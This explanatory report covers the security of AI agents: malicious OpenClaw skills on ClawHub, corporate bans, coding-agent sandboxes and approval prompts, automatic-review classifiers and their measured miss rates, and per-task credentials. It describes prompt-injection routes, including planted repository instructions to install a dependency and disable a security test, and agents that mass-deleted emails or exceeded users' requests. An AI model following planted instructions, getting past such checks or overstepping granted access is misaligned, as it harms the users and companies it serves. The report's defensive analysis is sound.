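An agent in Chrome works on websites, and an administrator can switch it off by policy. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that an employee installs on the computer itself, where it can open files, run shell commands and use any accounts the employee connects. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched it as Clawdbot in November 2025. It was renamed Moltbot and then, on 29 January 2026, OpenClaw. Less than two weeks later, large companies were banning it from work computers.

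### A program that keeps running

OpenClaw's core is the gateway, a process that runs continuously on a computer. The employee writes to it from WhatsApp, Slack, iMessage or another chat program. The gateway checks who sent the message, tracks the conversation and passes the request on, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. A language model then chooses the steps, and OpenClaw carries them out with its tools. An employee on a train could ask it to find a supplier's contract on the office computer and email it to a colleague. OpenClaw's project page also lists as uses checking inboxes, coordinating calendars and automating recurring tasks, which can run without a new message each time.

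An operating system normally gives a program the rights of the user who starts it. According to OpenClaw's documentation, tools run directly on the host computer in the main session unless the user configures a sandbox. By default, the agent therefore inherits the employee's permissions for nearly everything on the machine, including any passwords and tokens that other programs have saved in readable files. This freedom is much of the attraction. Ben Seri of the security company Zafran told Fortune (2026) that OpenClaw "has no rules."

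Even when OpenClaw works as intended, company data can leave through the model provider and the chat service. OpenClaw can use a model on the user's own machine or on a provider's servers. If it uses a provider's model, the text of a contract the agent reads may go to that provider. The employee's instructions and the agent's answers also pass through the chat service. In freeCodeCamp's tutorial, the user signs up for a personal Anthropic account and links a WhatsApp account. An employee who follows the tutorial at work chooses both companies, and the employer may have no agreement with either and no administrator access to see what data they receive.

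### Skills as unapproved software

A skill is a package that teaches the agent a new kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms. It consists mainly of an instruction file called SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts. Users share skills on ClawHub, a public registry. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 33,399 listings there in March 2026, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July.

When a company reviews OpenClaw and adds it to the allow-list, the review doesn't cover skills that employees install later. A new skill can give the agent instructions and scripts that the reviewer never saw, but the allow-list still permits the agent because the program is still OpenClaw. If the skill contains only written instructions, there is no new program for the list to check. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (19 February 2026), guidance from its security researchers, therefore compares installing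 a skill to installing privileged code and recommends a separate approval for each skill. It adds that in loosely configured setups the agent may install a skill without asking anyone.

Reading the skill beforehand gives only limited protection. Xiong and Zhang distinguish between the instructions in a skill's text, what the host computer allows and what the agent does when it runs. The same text can be harmless in a sandbox and dangerous on a laptop with saved passwords. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, adds that an ordinary malicious package usually acts when someone installs or loads it, while a malicious skill acts in the middle of a job the user requested. Collecting passwords can then look like part of logging in, and gathering files like preparation for the task.

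Removing a malicious skill may not undo the damage. In Microsoft's example of an attack, the skill obtains the agent's tokens and the attacker uses them through ordinary interfaces, so the activity looks like normal automation. The attacker then changes the agent's configuration, for instance by adding a scheduled task or a new OAuth consent. As with the stolen Context.ai tokens, the attacker can keep access after the software that exposed it is removed. A malicious message can also alter the instructions an agent saves between sessions. Some agents regularly read Moltbook, a site where agents post to one another, so a single post could reach many of them.

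A company can apply the allow-list to skills as well as programs. Microsoft recommends restricting the sources and publishers from which an agent may install skills, fixing the version of each approved skill, and reviewing updates. This prevents an approved skill from being updated without review, but somebody has to read each skill, and an employee who needs a new one to fill in a PDF form has to wait for approval.

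### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers began publishing malicious skills on ClawHub almost as soon as it became popular. Koi, which sells scanning software, reported in *ClawHavoc* (2026) that 341 of the 2,857 skills then listed were malicious, and that 335 of those appeared to come from one campaign. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), anyone could publish a skill with only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated download counts and ratings to rank higher. Their skills installed software that stole browser passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

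| Date in 2026 | Count by | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| 16 February | Koi | 824 | over 10,700 | about 7.7% |
| 20 April | *From Instructions to Exploits* | 627 | 66,157 | 0.9% |

*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) is the source of the last row. It used program analysis to flag 2,473 suspicious skills and confirmed 627 by running them and reviewing the evidence by hand. The falling share partly reflects the registry's growth, and the two teams used different methods, so the table doesn't show that ClawHub became twelve times safer. Other counts vary even more. By 5 February, the security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, cites an early Bitdefender estimate that about 17 percent of the skills Bitdefender analysed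 were malicious.

These counts of listings don't show how many people installed a malicious skill or how many employers lost data. Download counts are unreliable because the attackers inflated them.

In each count, a few publishers were responsible for most of the malicious skills. One account had contributed 677 of the skills Antiy counted. By 15 July, ClawHub no longer listed any of the confirmed malicious skills from the two largest publishers in the April study, and only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable, all with a warning label. Removal evidently works once someone has identified a skill, but it doesn't protect people who installed the skill before then.

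OpenClaw first responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check published skills and rescan them daily, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills. Xiong and Zhang tested how far a company could rely on such checks. ClawHub displays results from three scanners, which disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered. Two security specialists then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Of the skills they judged to need human review, the best scanner had flagged 61 percent and the worst 22 percent.

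Those rates apply to 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could verify, not to the whole registry. The specialists also flagged privacy and financial concerns, which a malware scanner might reasonably not flag, but a clean scan is still weak evidence that a skill is safe. User feedback adds little, since almost 78 percent of the listings had neither stars nor comments. About 85 percent of the readable skills contained text associated with sensitive capabilities, such as running commands or using credentials. Most of those skills are probably legitimate, because an agent can do little without running commands, and this makes the harmful ones harder to identify.

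### Unwanted messages and deleted emails

OpenClaw has also caused trouble without an attacker. One user reported that it sent hundreds of unwanted messages after getting access to iMessage, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg article published in The Star. Palazzolo reports in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* that it started mass-deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend.

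Two anecdotes don't show how often this happens, but both agents misused access that their users had deliberately given them. Screening every skill would not have stopped an agent from misjudging which messages to send or delete. A limit on messages per hour, or a mailbox that keeps deleted mail for a month, would have reduced the harm in either case.

### Bans in South Korea and China

In early February 2026, the South Korean search company Naver, messaging company Kakao and second-hand marketplace Danggeun restricted OpenClaw, as Seo reported in *AI Freely Controls Computers* (2026). Kakao said it had restricted the agent on its internal network and work devices "to protect the company's information assets". The restrictions also applied to developers, who would have been best able to configure a sandbox.

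Kakao allows OpenClaw in some settings. Around the same time or later, it let people connect OpenClaw to PlayMCP, its platform of tools for agents, which includes a calendar and a gift service, according to Digital Today's *Kakao PlayMCP supports integration with open source AI OpenClaw*. An employee's agent on Kakao's network could expose everyone's data, not just the data of one customer whose agent books something in a Kakao calendar.

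In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning against OpenClaw on office computers. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that some notices banned certain employees from installing it, even on personal phones that used the company's network, while others required only prior approval. Several organisations had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* adds that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published guidelines and the central bank issued a warning about AI in finance.

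Meanwhile, several Chinese cities were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that built on OpenClaw. These policies are compatible, because a start-up with little confidential data can take a risk that a state bank cannot.

### Microsoft's advice on separate machines

Microsoft reached a similar conclusion about ordinary office computers. It said companies should treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and should not run it on a standard workstation. For most organisations, it suggested, the right decision might be not to deploy it. A company that still wants to test OpenClaw should meet these conditions:

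- **Machine.** The agent runs on a separate computer or a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which nobody uses for daily work.
- **Accounts.** It has its own accounts and tokens with few privileges, and the company replaces the credentials regularly.
- **Data.** It can reach only data that is not sensitive.
- **Recovery.** Staff check its saved instructions for unexpected changes, reinstall it regularly and rebuild it at once if it behaves strangely.

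A malicious skill on such a machine would find no personal passwords, no customer files and only a few tokens of limited value. But the agent would also lose most of its appeal, because it could not clear the employee's inbox or find last year's contract, though it could still compare public prices or try out code.

A company can recover some of that by sharing selected items with the agent's own account. For example, an employee could share a calendar that shows only when they are busy, so the agent could propose meeting times. Forwarding customer emails would be more useful but would break the rule on sensitive data. TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs*, written for heads of information security, recommends this kind of managed use over an outright ban. It advises companies to name the teams that may run OpenClaw and the data it may reach, and to review each installation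 as they would a privileged account.

### Vendors' versions of OpenClaw

Other companies soon offered agents that they said were easier to use or safer. In late February, MiniMax launched MaxClaw, built on OpenClaw, and Tencent and Alibaba promoted versions that users could set up with one click. Hancom's *What are AI Agent Security Risks* describes three products that separate the agent from the employee's computer in different ways. Hancom sells a competing system for companies that want to keep agents on their own networks.

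Nvidia's NemoClaw runs the agent in an isolated environment. This can protect other files on the same computer, but it doesn't limit what the agent does with an email account the employee has connected. Genspark Claw runs in a dedicated cloud, where a malicious skill could not read the laptop's disk. Any work files the employee gives it would be on servers outside the company, and the company would depend on the vendor for a record of the commands that ran there. Perplexity's Personal Computer uses a dedicated local device. If the employee owns that device, the company's monitoring software is probably not on it.

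Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) announced a way to confine agents on ordinary Windows computers. Administrators will be able to set limits for a particular agent through Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents, and through Microsoft's login and device management tools. One option restricts which files and network addresses model-written code can use. Microsoft planned an early preview, with more features in later releases. If the limits work as described, a company could let an agent use one project folder on an employee's normal computer, which would be more convenient than a second machine. The company would still have to decide which accounts and skills the agent gets.

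### Surveys of employees who bypass approval

On 29 September 2026 Delinea (2026) published two surveys of people at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 employees. One covered 2,254 IT and security leaders and the other 2,250 employees outside IT, in eight countries including the US, the UK, Germany and India. Of the employees outside IT, 76 percent said they had at some point bypassed the required approval process for using AI, and 60 percent said they had felt pressure to use AI with confidential or sensitive data without being sure that the rules allowed it.

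The 76 percent figure counts someone who once pasted a paragraph into an unapproved chatbot the same as someone who runs OpenClaw on a work laptop every day, so it isn't an estimate of shadow agents. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles* reports a more informative figure from the same research, that 48 percent of employees always or regularly access company data through AI without formal approval. Among the IT leaders, 34 percent admitted that the most recent AI access in their organisation had come from a business team without oversight or from an employee without formal approval.

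Delinea sells software that checks an agent's permissions at the moment it acts, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that companies need such checks. Its survey's answers may still be accurate, but other surveys show that results depend heavily on the question asked. SailPoint, which sells similar products, found that 35 percent of respondents had shared data through external tools instead of approved ones, according to ITPro's *UK firms left in the dark over what workers are sharing*. In Delinea's survey, 99.7 percent of organisations had a formal policy on the data AI may access, but a company can easily have such a policy without a strategy for managing AI. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, from another vendor of login software, found that barely half had such a strategy.

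Companies also often lack full control over the agents they approve. Half of the organisations in Delinea's research let agents act with the rights of whoever started them. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* notes that those rights may include privileges an employee has accumulated over years. Forty-two percent of organisations had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when a session ended. Only 36 percent of IT leaders could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it.

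### Whether a ban hides the agents

SANS, a security training organisation, argues that constant refusals create two systems, an official one full of committees and a hidden one in which employees get their work done. A ban is also unlikely to persuade employees if senior managers ignore it. In *Sunlight AI*, Lee describes being asked, at a discussion with 40 leaders from business and government, how to handle executives who already used banned tools. The group spent the next two hours on the subject.

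The surveys are consistent with this argument but don't establish it. They show that many employees bypass approval, but they don't compare companies that banned a tool with similar companies that allowed it. SANS quotes a study in which 40 percent of companies had bought official AI subscriptions, while more than 90 percent had workers who used personal AI tools for work. If both figures describe the same companies, at least three quarters of those with subscriptions still had employees using personal tools, which suggests that the usual remedy of buying an approved tool has limits.

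A company that bans OpenClaw can still look for it on its own computers. Microsoft has published searches for OpenClaw's process, under all three of its names, and for commands that install skills. They would miss a variant with a different name, and they cover only computers that report to the company's security software. The company can't see an agent that an employee moves to a personal laptop. But an agent there can't run commands on the work computer or read its saved passwords, and it can't reach internal systems if the company refuses connections from personal devices. It can still read any document the employee copies to the laptop. The ban would therefore make some use harder to see but reduce what a malicious skill could steal.

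The case for banning OpenClaw on ordinary work computers was strong in February 2026, when roughly one in eight skills listed on ClawHub was malicious. ClawHub has since removed many of them, but scanners still miss too much for a company to let employees install whatever they like. Blocking OpenClaw on those computers is reasonable if people with a real use for it can quickly get a separate machine, and if an approved agent can handle common requests such as scheduling. The company also needs to find out where OpenClaw is already installed. Some of the Chinese notices required employees to report installations, and employees are more likely to do so if reporting leads to a security check rather than punishment.

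## Which commands a coding agent may run

A company that bans OpenClaw from work computers may still give its developers a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Coding agents also run shell commands on the developer's computer, and without limits they can do whatever the developer can do there. Claude Code and Codex both have command rules, approval prompts and a sandbox, and an administrator can enforce many of the settings across the company.

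### From proposal to log

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to repair a web page, and the model proposes `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The model cannot run the command itself. Claude Code, the program around the model, checks the command and then runs or refuses it, so a rule holds even if the model ignores its instructions. Anthropic's documentation describes the checks on permission, and Anthropic's separate page on the sandbox describes the limits on a running command:

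1. **Hooks.** A company can install its own scripts, called hooks, that inspect a command before it runs. If a hook blocks the command, nothing later can approve it.
2. **Permission rules.** Claude Code compares the command with its deny rules, then with rules that require a question, then with its allow rules. The first match decides, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule.
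3. **Approval prompt.** In Manual mode, if no rule settles the matter, the developer sees the command and a short description. They can refuse it, approve it once, or approve `npm test` with any options from then on, which saves an allow rule for that repository. Simple commands that only read, such as listing a folder, normally need no prompt.
4. **Sandbox.** If the sandbox is on, the operating system confines the command and every process it starts. They can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added.
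5. **Network limit.** A sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program that compares each requested address with an allow-list. The list starts empty, and in Manual mode the developer decides about each new address.
6. **Log.** The company can have Claude Code export usage data to a monitoring system, as an example settings file from Anthropic does.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so in an ordinary Manual mode session the developer's answers to permission prompts are the main protection. With the sandbox on, most commands inside it run without a prompt. They can still read nearly all the files on the computer, including files with saved passwords, unless someone blocks those files.

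Codex runs commands in a sandbox where, by default, they can write only in the project folder and have no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It would run `npm test` there immediately and ask the developer only if a command needed to write elsewhere or use the network. Codex can also export a log that includes each approval decision, whether a person or a setting made that decision, and part of the command's output. This export is off by default, so a company that never turned it on may have little to examine after an incident.

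OpenAI also runs Codex on its own servers. Set-up scripts there install software before the agent starts, and they can use the network and any secrets the customer has supplied. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the customer has allowed internet access.

### Why command names are a coarse control

A permission rule applies to the text of a command. This works well for a command that does one thing, such as `git log`, which shows a project's history, but badly for programs that run other code, such as Python, build tools and package installers. A build tool follows instructions in the project's files, which the agent may have just edited. A package installer downloads code from outside the company and may run part of it during installation.

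In each case somebody approved a familiar name, and the computer then ran code that nobody had reviewed. Anthropic similarly warns about environment runners, which set up a working environment and start another program inside it. A rule that allows the runner with any options also allows whatever it starts, so Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command.

Anthropic says that a rule denying a command by name covers the form in which Claude usually writes the command but "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the same program can run in other ways. It also says that rules that try to restrict a command's options are fragile.

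A sandbox avoids this problem because it limits what the running process can do, whatever the command is called. Zhou and Zhang make the same point about confinement in general, which covers actions that checks on individual tool calls may miss. But Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files, its hooks, and its local connectors to other applications all run outside the sandbox. The University of Vermont therefore warns in its IT guidance that blocking a file from either shell commands or the built-in tools doesn't automatically block it from the other. To keep a password file from Claude Code, an administrator has to block it in both the permission rules and the sandbox.

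A narrow allow-list also produces more prompts, and developers widen it to avoid them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed an interpreter, which Anthropic considers almost equivalent. It is unclear whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, but either way, at least about a quarter of active users had a rule that let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips prompts.

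### Settings a developer cannot loosen

Anthropic calls the settings that an administrator fixes "managed settings", while OpenAI calls them "requirements". The table compares what administrators can enforce with each, based on Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Managed configuration*.

| Aim | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict commands | Fixed deny rules, with an option to ignore every rule a developer writes | Fixed rules that forbid a command or require a prompt |
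| Prevent unrestricted use | Disable the mode that skips prompts | Limit the approval policies and sandbox modes a developer can choose |
| Require the sandbox | Turn it on, refuse to start without it, and forbid retries outside it | Permit only the read-only and project-folder modes |
| Limit the network | Allow only the administrator's domains in the sandbox | Make the administrator's list of domains exclusive |
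| Protect secret files | Block them for the file tools and for sandboxed commands | Block reads of named files and folders |
| Choose the reviewer | Disable automatic review | Require automatic review, or let developers choose |

These settings take away some of the agent's permissions without changing the developer's. A developer who needs a command that the agent is forbidden to run can run it by hand in an ordinary terminal.

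Even after an administrator has filled in every row, a developer using Claude Code can still name commands that should run outside the required sandbox and add folders that sandboxed commands may write to. Anthropic offers no setting that lets only administrators change those two lists. But Claude Code ignores such additions when they come from a repository's own files, so a downloaded project can't loosen a required sandbox by itself.

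Codex administrators can set managed defaults and requirements. Defaults apply each time Codex starts, but the developer can change them during the session. Requirements are meant to hold throughout the session, but those that Codex fetches from OpenAI's servers apply only on a "best-effort" basis. If Codex has no valid saved copy and cannot fetch a new one, it continues without them. A company can avoid depending on that connection by installing the requirements file on each computer.

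Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, so if an administrator requires the sandbox, Claude Code won't start there unless developers use a Linux environment. Codex has a sandbox for Windows, but its fixed limits on reading files don't cover shell commands there.

### An agent fixing a parser bug

OpenAI's August 2026 guide for security managers includes an example in which these controls have to work together. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, a program that interprets structured text. The agent may inspect a private repository, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, a proposed change for other people to review. But the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved dependency (a package of outside code) and disable a security test.

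| Step | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the planted text | Nothing, because it needs to read the repository |
| It decides to follow the text | The model's training and instructions |
| It starts the package installer | A command rule or a policy on dependencies |
| The installer downloads the package | The network limit, if the source is not on the allow-list |
| The package's code runs | The sandbox limits what the code can change and contact |
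| The agent disables the security test | A repository policy that protects the test |
| It opens a draft pull request | Nothing, because this is part of the task |
| The change enters the main code | The agent has no permission to merge it, and a reviewer can reject it |

OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence. It relies on dependency and repository policies to block the unsafe changes, and on a task grant that lets the agent propose a fix but not merge it. Network limits and logs help contain and investigate the attempt. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but OpenAI concludes that the controls keep the effects out of production.

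That conclusion doesn't cover the developer's computer, where the package's code could run during installation or testing, before anyone reviews the pull request. The network limit may not help, because if the project needs a public package registry, the registry's address will be on the allow-list, and approved and unapproved packages share that address. A company can close this gap by running its own registry of reviewed packages and listing only that one. Otherwise the company depends on the sandbox to contain the code, and in Claude Code an administrator should first block access to the files with saved passwords.

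The sandbox would let the agent disable the security test, because that is an ordinary edit inside the project folder. Claude Code's automatic review doesn't examine such edits either, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, because people can review them later through version control. To protect these tests, a repository could require someone from the security team to approve any change to them. The agent could still finish the parser fix without waiting for approval.

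### What approval prompts cost

With invented numbers, suppose a developer answers 200 prompts a day and each takes 20 seconds to read and decide:

200 × 20 seconds = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

Ten prompts take 200 seconds in total, or about 3 minutes. This excludes the time a developer needs to return to other work and the time an agent waits when nobody is at the computer.

Anthropic introduced the sandbox partly to reduce this work. Its post *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use. In the invented example, that would leave 32 prompts, or about 11 minutes. The saving could be smaller elsewhere, because Anthropic measured use by its own staff, whose projects and tools may suit the sandbox unusually well. The figure also doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

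Developers can already save time by approving prompts without reading them. Anthropic reported from its usage data that people approved about 93 percent of prompts when it introduced auto mode, and it reported 97 percent in an August 2026 post. Anthropic says that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The approval rate alone cannot prove this, because most proposed commands are probably harmless and a careful developer would approve them too. Users do refuse some requests, as they rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

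Anthropic's controlled study provides better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding task in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. They refused about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only six that a tester had refused. These counts imply that both the tester and the review missed 110 commands, slightly more than a tenth.

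The testers were not working on their own code, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them, so a developer connected to a live customer database might read more carefully. The study still shows that a prompt can fail even when the danger is obvious. The decline during longer sessions fits Anthropic's explanation. In the invented example, if all 200 prompts came in one session, three quarters would come after the fiftieth.

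### How automatic review works, and how often it errs

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow each action. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode, but that it would initially remain optional for Enterprise customers. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain injected instructions.

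A fast yes-or-no check runs first and tends to block unclear cases. If it flags an action, the model checks again, this time reasoning about whether the user authorised it. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user decides.

Anthropic measured the error rates on three sets of actions when it introduced the feature:

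| Actions tested | Number | Fast check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second look therefore removes nearly all the unnecessary refusals but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent figure is the most relevant to overeager agents but also the least certain, because it comes from only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

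In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier let a dangerous action through, it had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a pull request does not necessarily permit it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers the classifier a large improvement over skipping permission prompts, but arguably worse for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

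Anthropic's later comparison of real sessions also favoured auto mode. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical.

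Two outside organisations also tested auto mode under arrangements with Anthropic, which published the results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo shared. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent across the shared attacks and a set that Anthropic never saw. On the unseen set, the new version of the classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

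Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The latest Claude models resisted all but 0.09 percent of attacks even without permission prompts or auto mode's classifier, so the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier adds.

The same test also measured Codex's Auto-review, in which a reviewer model answers approval requests instead of the user. When Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review. OpenAI had replaced that version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures, and the test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

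### Comparing prompts, sandboxes and automatic review

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | How it interrupts work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Commands that a person recognises as wrong | Dangerous commands that people approve out of habit, and hidden effects of a script | Each unapproved command waits for an answer |
| Sandbox with network limit | Changes outside permitted folders and connections to unlisted addresses | Damage inside the project, leaks through permitted addresses, and actions by tools outside the sandbox | Few prompts, but some tools fail until someone changes the settings |
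| Automatic review | Many destructive actions and data transfers that the user did not request | Actions that appear to have the user's consent, and edits it never examines | Occasional wrong refusals, which usually cost a retry |

Of the three, the sandbox is the most dependable within its limits, because it doesn't rely on a person's attention or a model's judgement. A network allow-list without Railway's address would have stopped the request that deleted PocketOS's database. But Anthropic warns that any permitted connection can leak data the agent can read. If the list includes GitHub, for example, an agent can send private code to a public project there. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network routes led Anthropic to revise its designs.

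The sandbox also breaks some ordinary tools. Docker, which runs software in containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect from it. When a command fails there, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. An existing allow rule for that command approves the retry without a prompt, so a developer who once allowed Python with any options may have weakened the sandbox too. Administrators can switch these retries off, but then they need to make exceptions for the tools developers use that fail in the sandbox.

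Automatic review is most useful for actions that sandbox rules cannot classify as safe or unsafe. For example, sending code to GitHub may be routine or a serious leak, depending on whether the project there is private. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether it is private before the agent sends anything. Codex's reviewer examines only requests that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox. Commands inside the sandbox run without review, which saves time, but users must rely on version control to undo any damage to the project itself.

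OpenAI says that an advisory check, such as a review model, should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. Its own staff use Codex with automatic review, but administrators require the sandbox, and the company's network rules require approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain. This arrangement is sensible for other companies too. The sandbox and fixed deny rules can block what no task should need, and automatic review can handle most requests for more access. Developers then get prompts only for a few decisions that depend on information the software lacks, such as whether a change to a live service can wait until the evening. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. A developer who gets ten prompts a day and spends a minute on each loses ten minutes, while 200 prompts at 20 seconds each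 take more than an hour.

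## Credentials limited to one task

A sandbox limits what a coding agent can do on the developer's computer. But when the agent sends a request to GitHub or the mail system, that service decides what to allow, based mainly on the agent's credential. The tokens in the PocketOS and Context.ai cases allowed far more than the work required. The main proposal for avoiding this is to keep delegation, in which the agent acts for a named employee, but to give the agent a separate credential for each task.

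### Four sets of permissions

Under this proposal, an operation goes ahead only if it belongs to four sets at once:

effective permissions = user ∩ agent ∩ task ∩ policy

The user set contains what the employee may do, and the agent set contains what the company lets this agent do for anyone. The task set contains what the job needs, and the policy set contains what company rules allow. Suppose Dana, a sales manager, asks an agent to prepare the report for Alice at the partner company. The finance department uses the same agent to approve invoices, and company policy forbids agents from uploading records to outside websites.

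| Operation | User | Agent | Task | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read last quarter's sales | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Email Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Email Bob | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read the team's salaries | Yes | No | No | Yes | Refused |
| Approve an invoice | No | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Upload sales to a charting website | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

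The agent could have done five things with permissions inherited from Dana, or a different set of five with only its own account, including approving an invoice for someone who has no right to approve one. Only two actions are in both sets, and the agent is now limited to those. An instruction in a sales record to send Bob a copy would fail even if the model followed it. The agent also can't use the charting website it had planned on, so it has to draw the chart with a local script or ask for an exception.

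Several researchers have proposed parts of this rule. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, require the system to check every action at the time of the request against the agent's identity and the authority it has received. Zhou and Zhang's task grant combines the user, task and policy sets. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, keeps an agent's authority within policy and a limit that its user sets. Administrators can write down the user, agent and policy sets in advance, but the task set is different for every request, so a person or a system has to work it out each time.

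### How token exchange works

A company can put much of the rule into practice with a method that predates today's agents. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how a program trades one token for another. The trade takes place at an authorization server, the service that issues tokens, which is often part of the company's login system. For Dana's report, it could work like this:

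1. **The user's token.** Dana logs in, and the agent's software receives a token that represents her. A field called "may_act" can name who is allowed to act for her.
2. **The agent's token.** The agent has its own token, which establishes which agent it is.
3. **The request.** The agent's software sends both tokens to the authorization server. It names the service it wants to use, here the sales application, and lists the scopes it wants.
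4. **The check.** The server validates both tokens. It can use "may_act" to confirm that this agent may act for Dana, and it applies the company's policy.
5. **The new token.** The server issues a token that works only at the sales application. The token names Dana as the user and, in a field called "act", the agent as the party acting for her. It permits reading last quarter's records and expires in ten minutes.
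6. **Use.** The agent presents the new token to the sales application, which checks it before returning any records.

The agent then repeats the exchange for the mail service. Someone who stole the sales token could use it to read those records for a few minutes, but not to send mail.

Red Hat recommends logging the "act" field. The field appears only if the agent's software sends the agent's token, which is optional. If the software doesn't send it, the new token represents Dana alone, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation.

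Narrowing is also optional. The authorization server determines how much of the user's scope to pass on, and it may pass on all of it. In the two examples where Jones and colleagues print the contents of both the user's token and the new one, the scope is identical. A company could therefore follow the standard exactly and still give every agent inherited permissions.

The request can even widen access by accident. A program may ask for one token that covers several services, but the token then carries every requested scope at every one of them. Suppose an agent needs to read files and write to a calendar. If it asks for both scopes at both services, it gets

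{read, write} × {files, calendar} = 4 permissions

including permission to change the files, when it needed two. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

### Passing work to another agent

Dana's agent may ask a second agent to check the figures. The second agent should receive no more than the first one has, a property that Ibrahim and Li call attenuation. The same intersection produces it, with the first agent's effective permissions in place of the user's. Suppose the checking agent can normally read both sales and salaries:

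{read sales, email Alice} ∩ {read sales, read salaries} ∩ {read sales} = {read sales}

The last of the three sets contains only the permissions needed for checking, and company policy still applies. The checking agent can't email Alice, and it can't use its usual access to salaries during this task. Each agent added to the chain brings another intersection, which can remove permissions but never add any.

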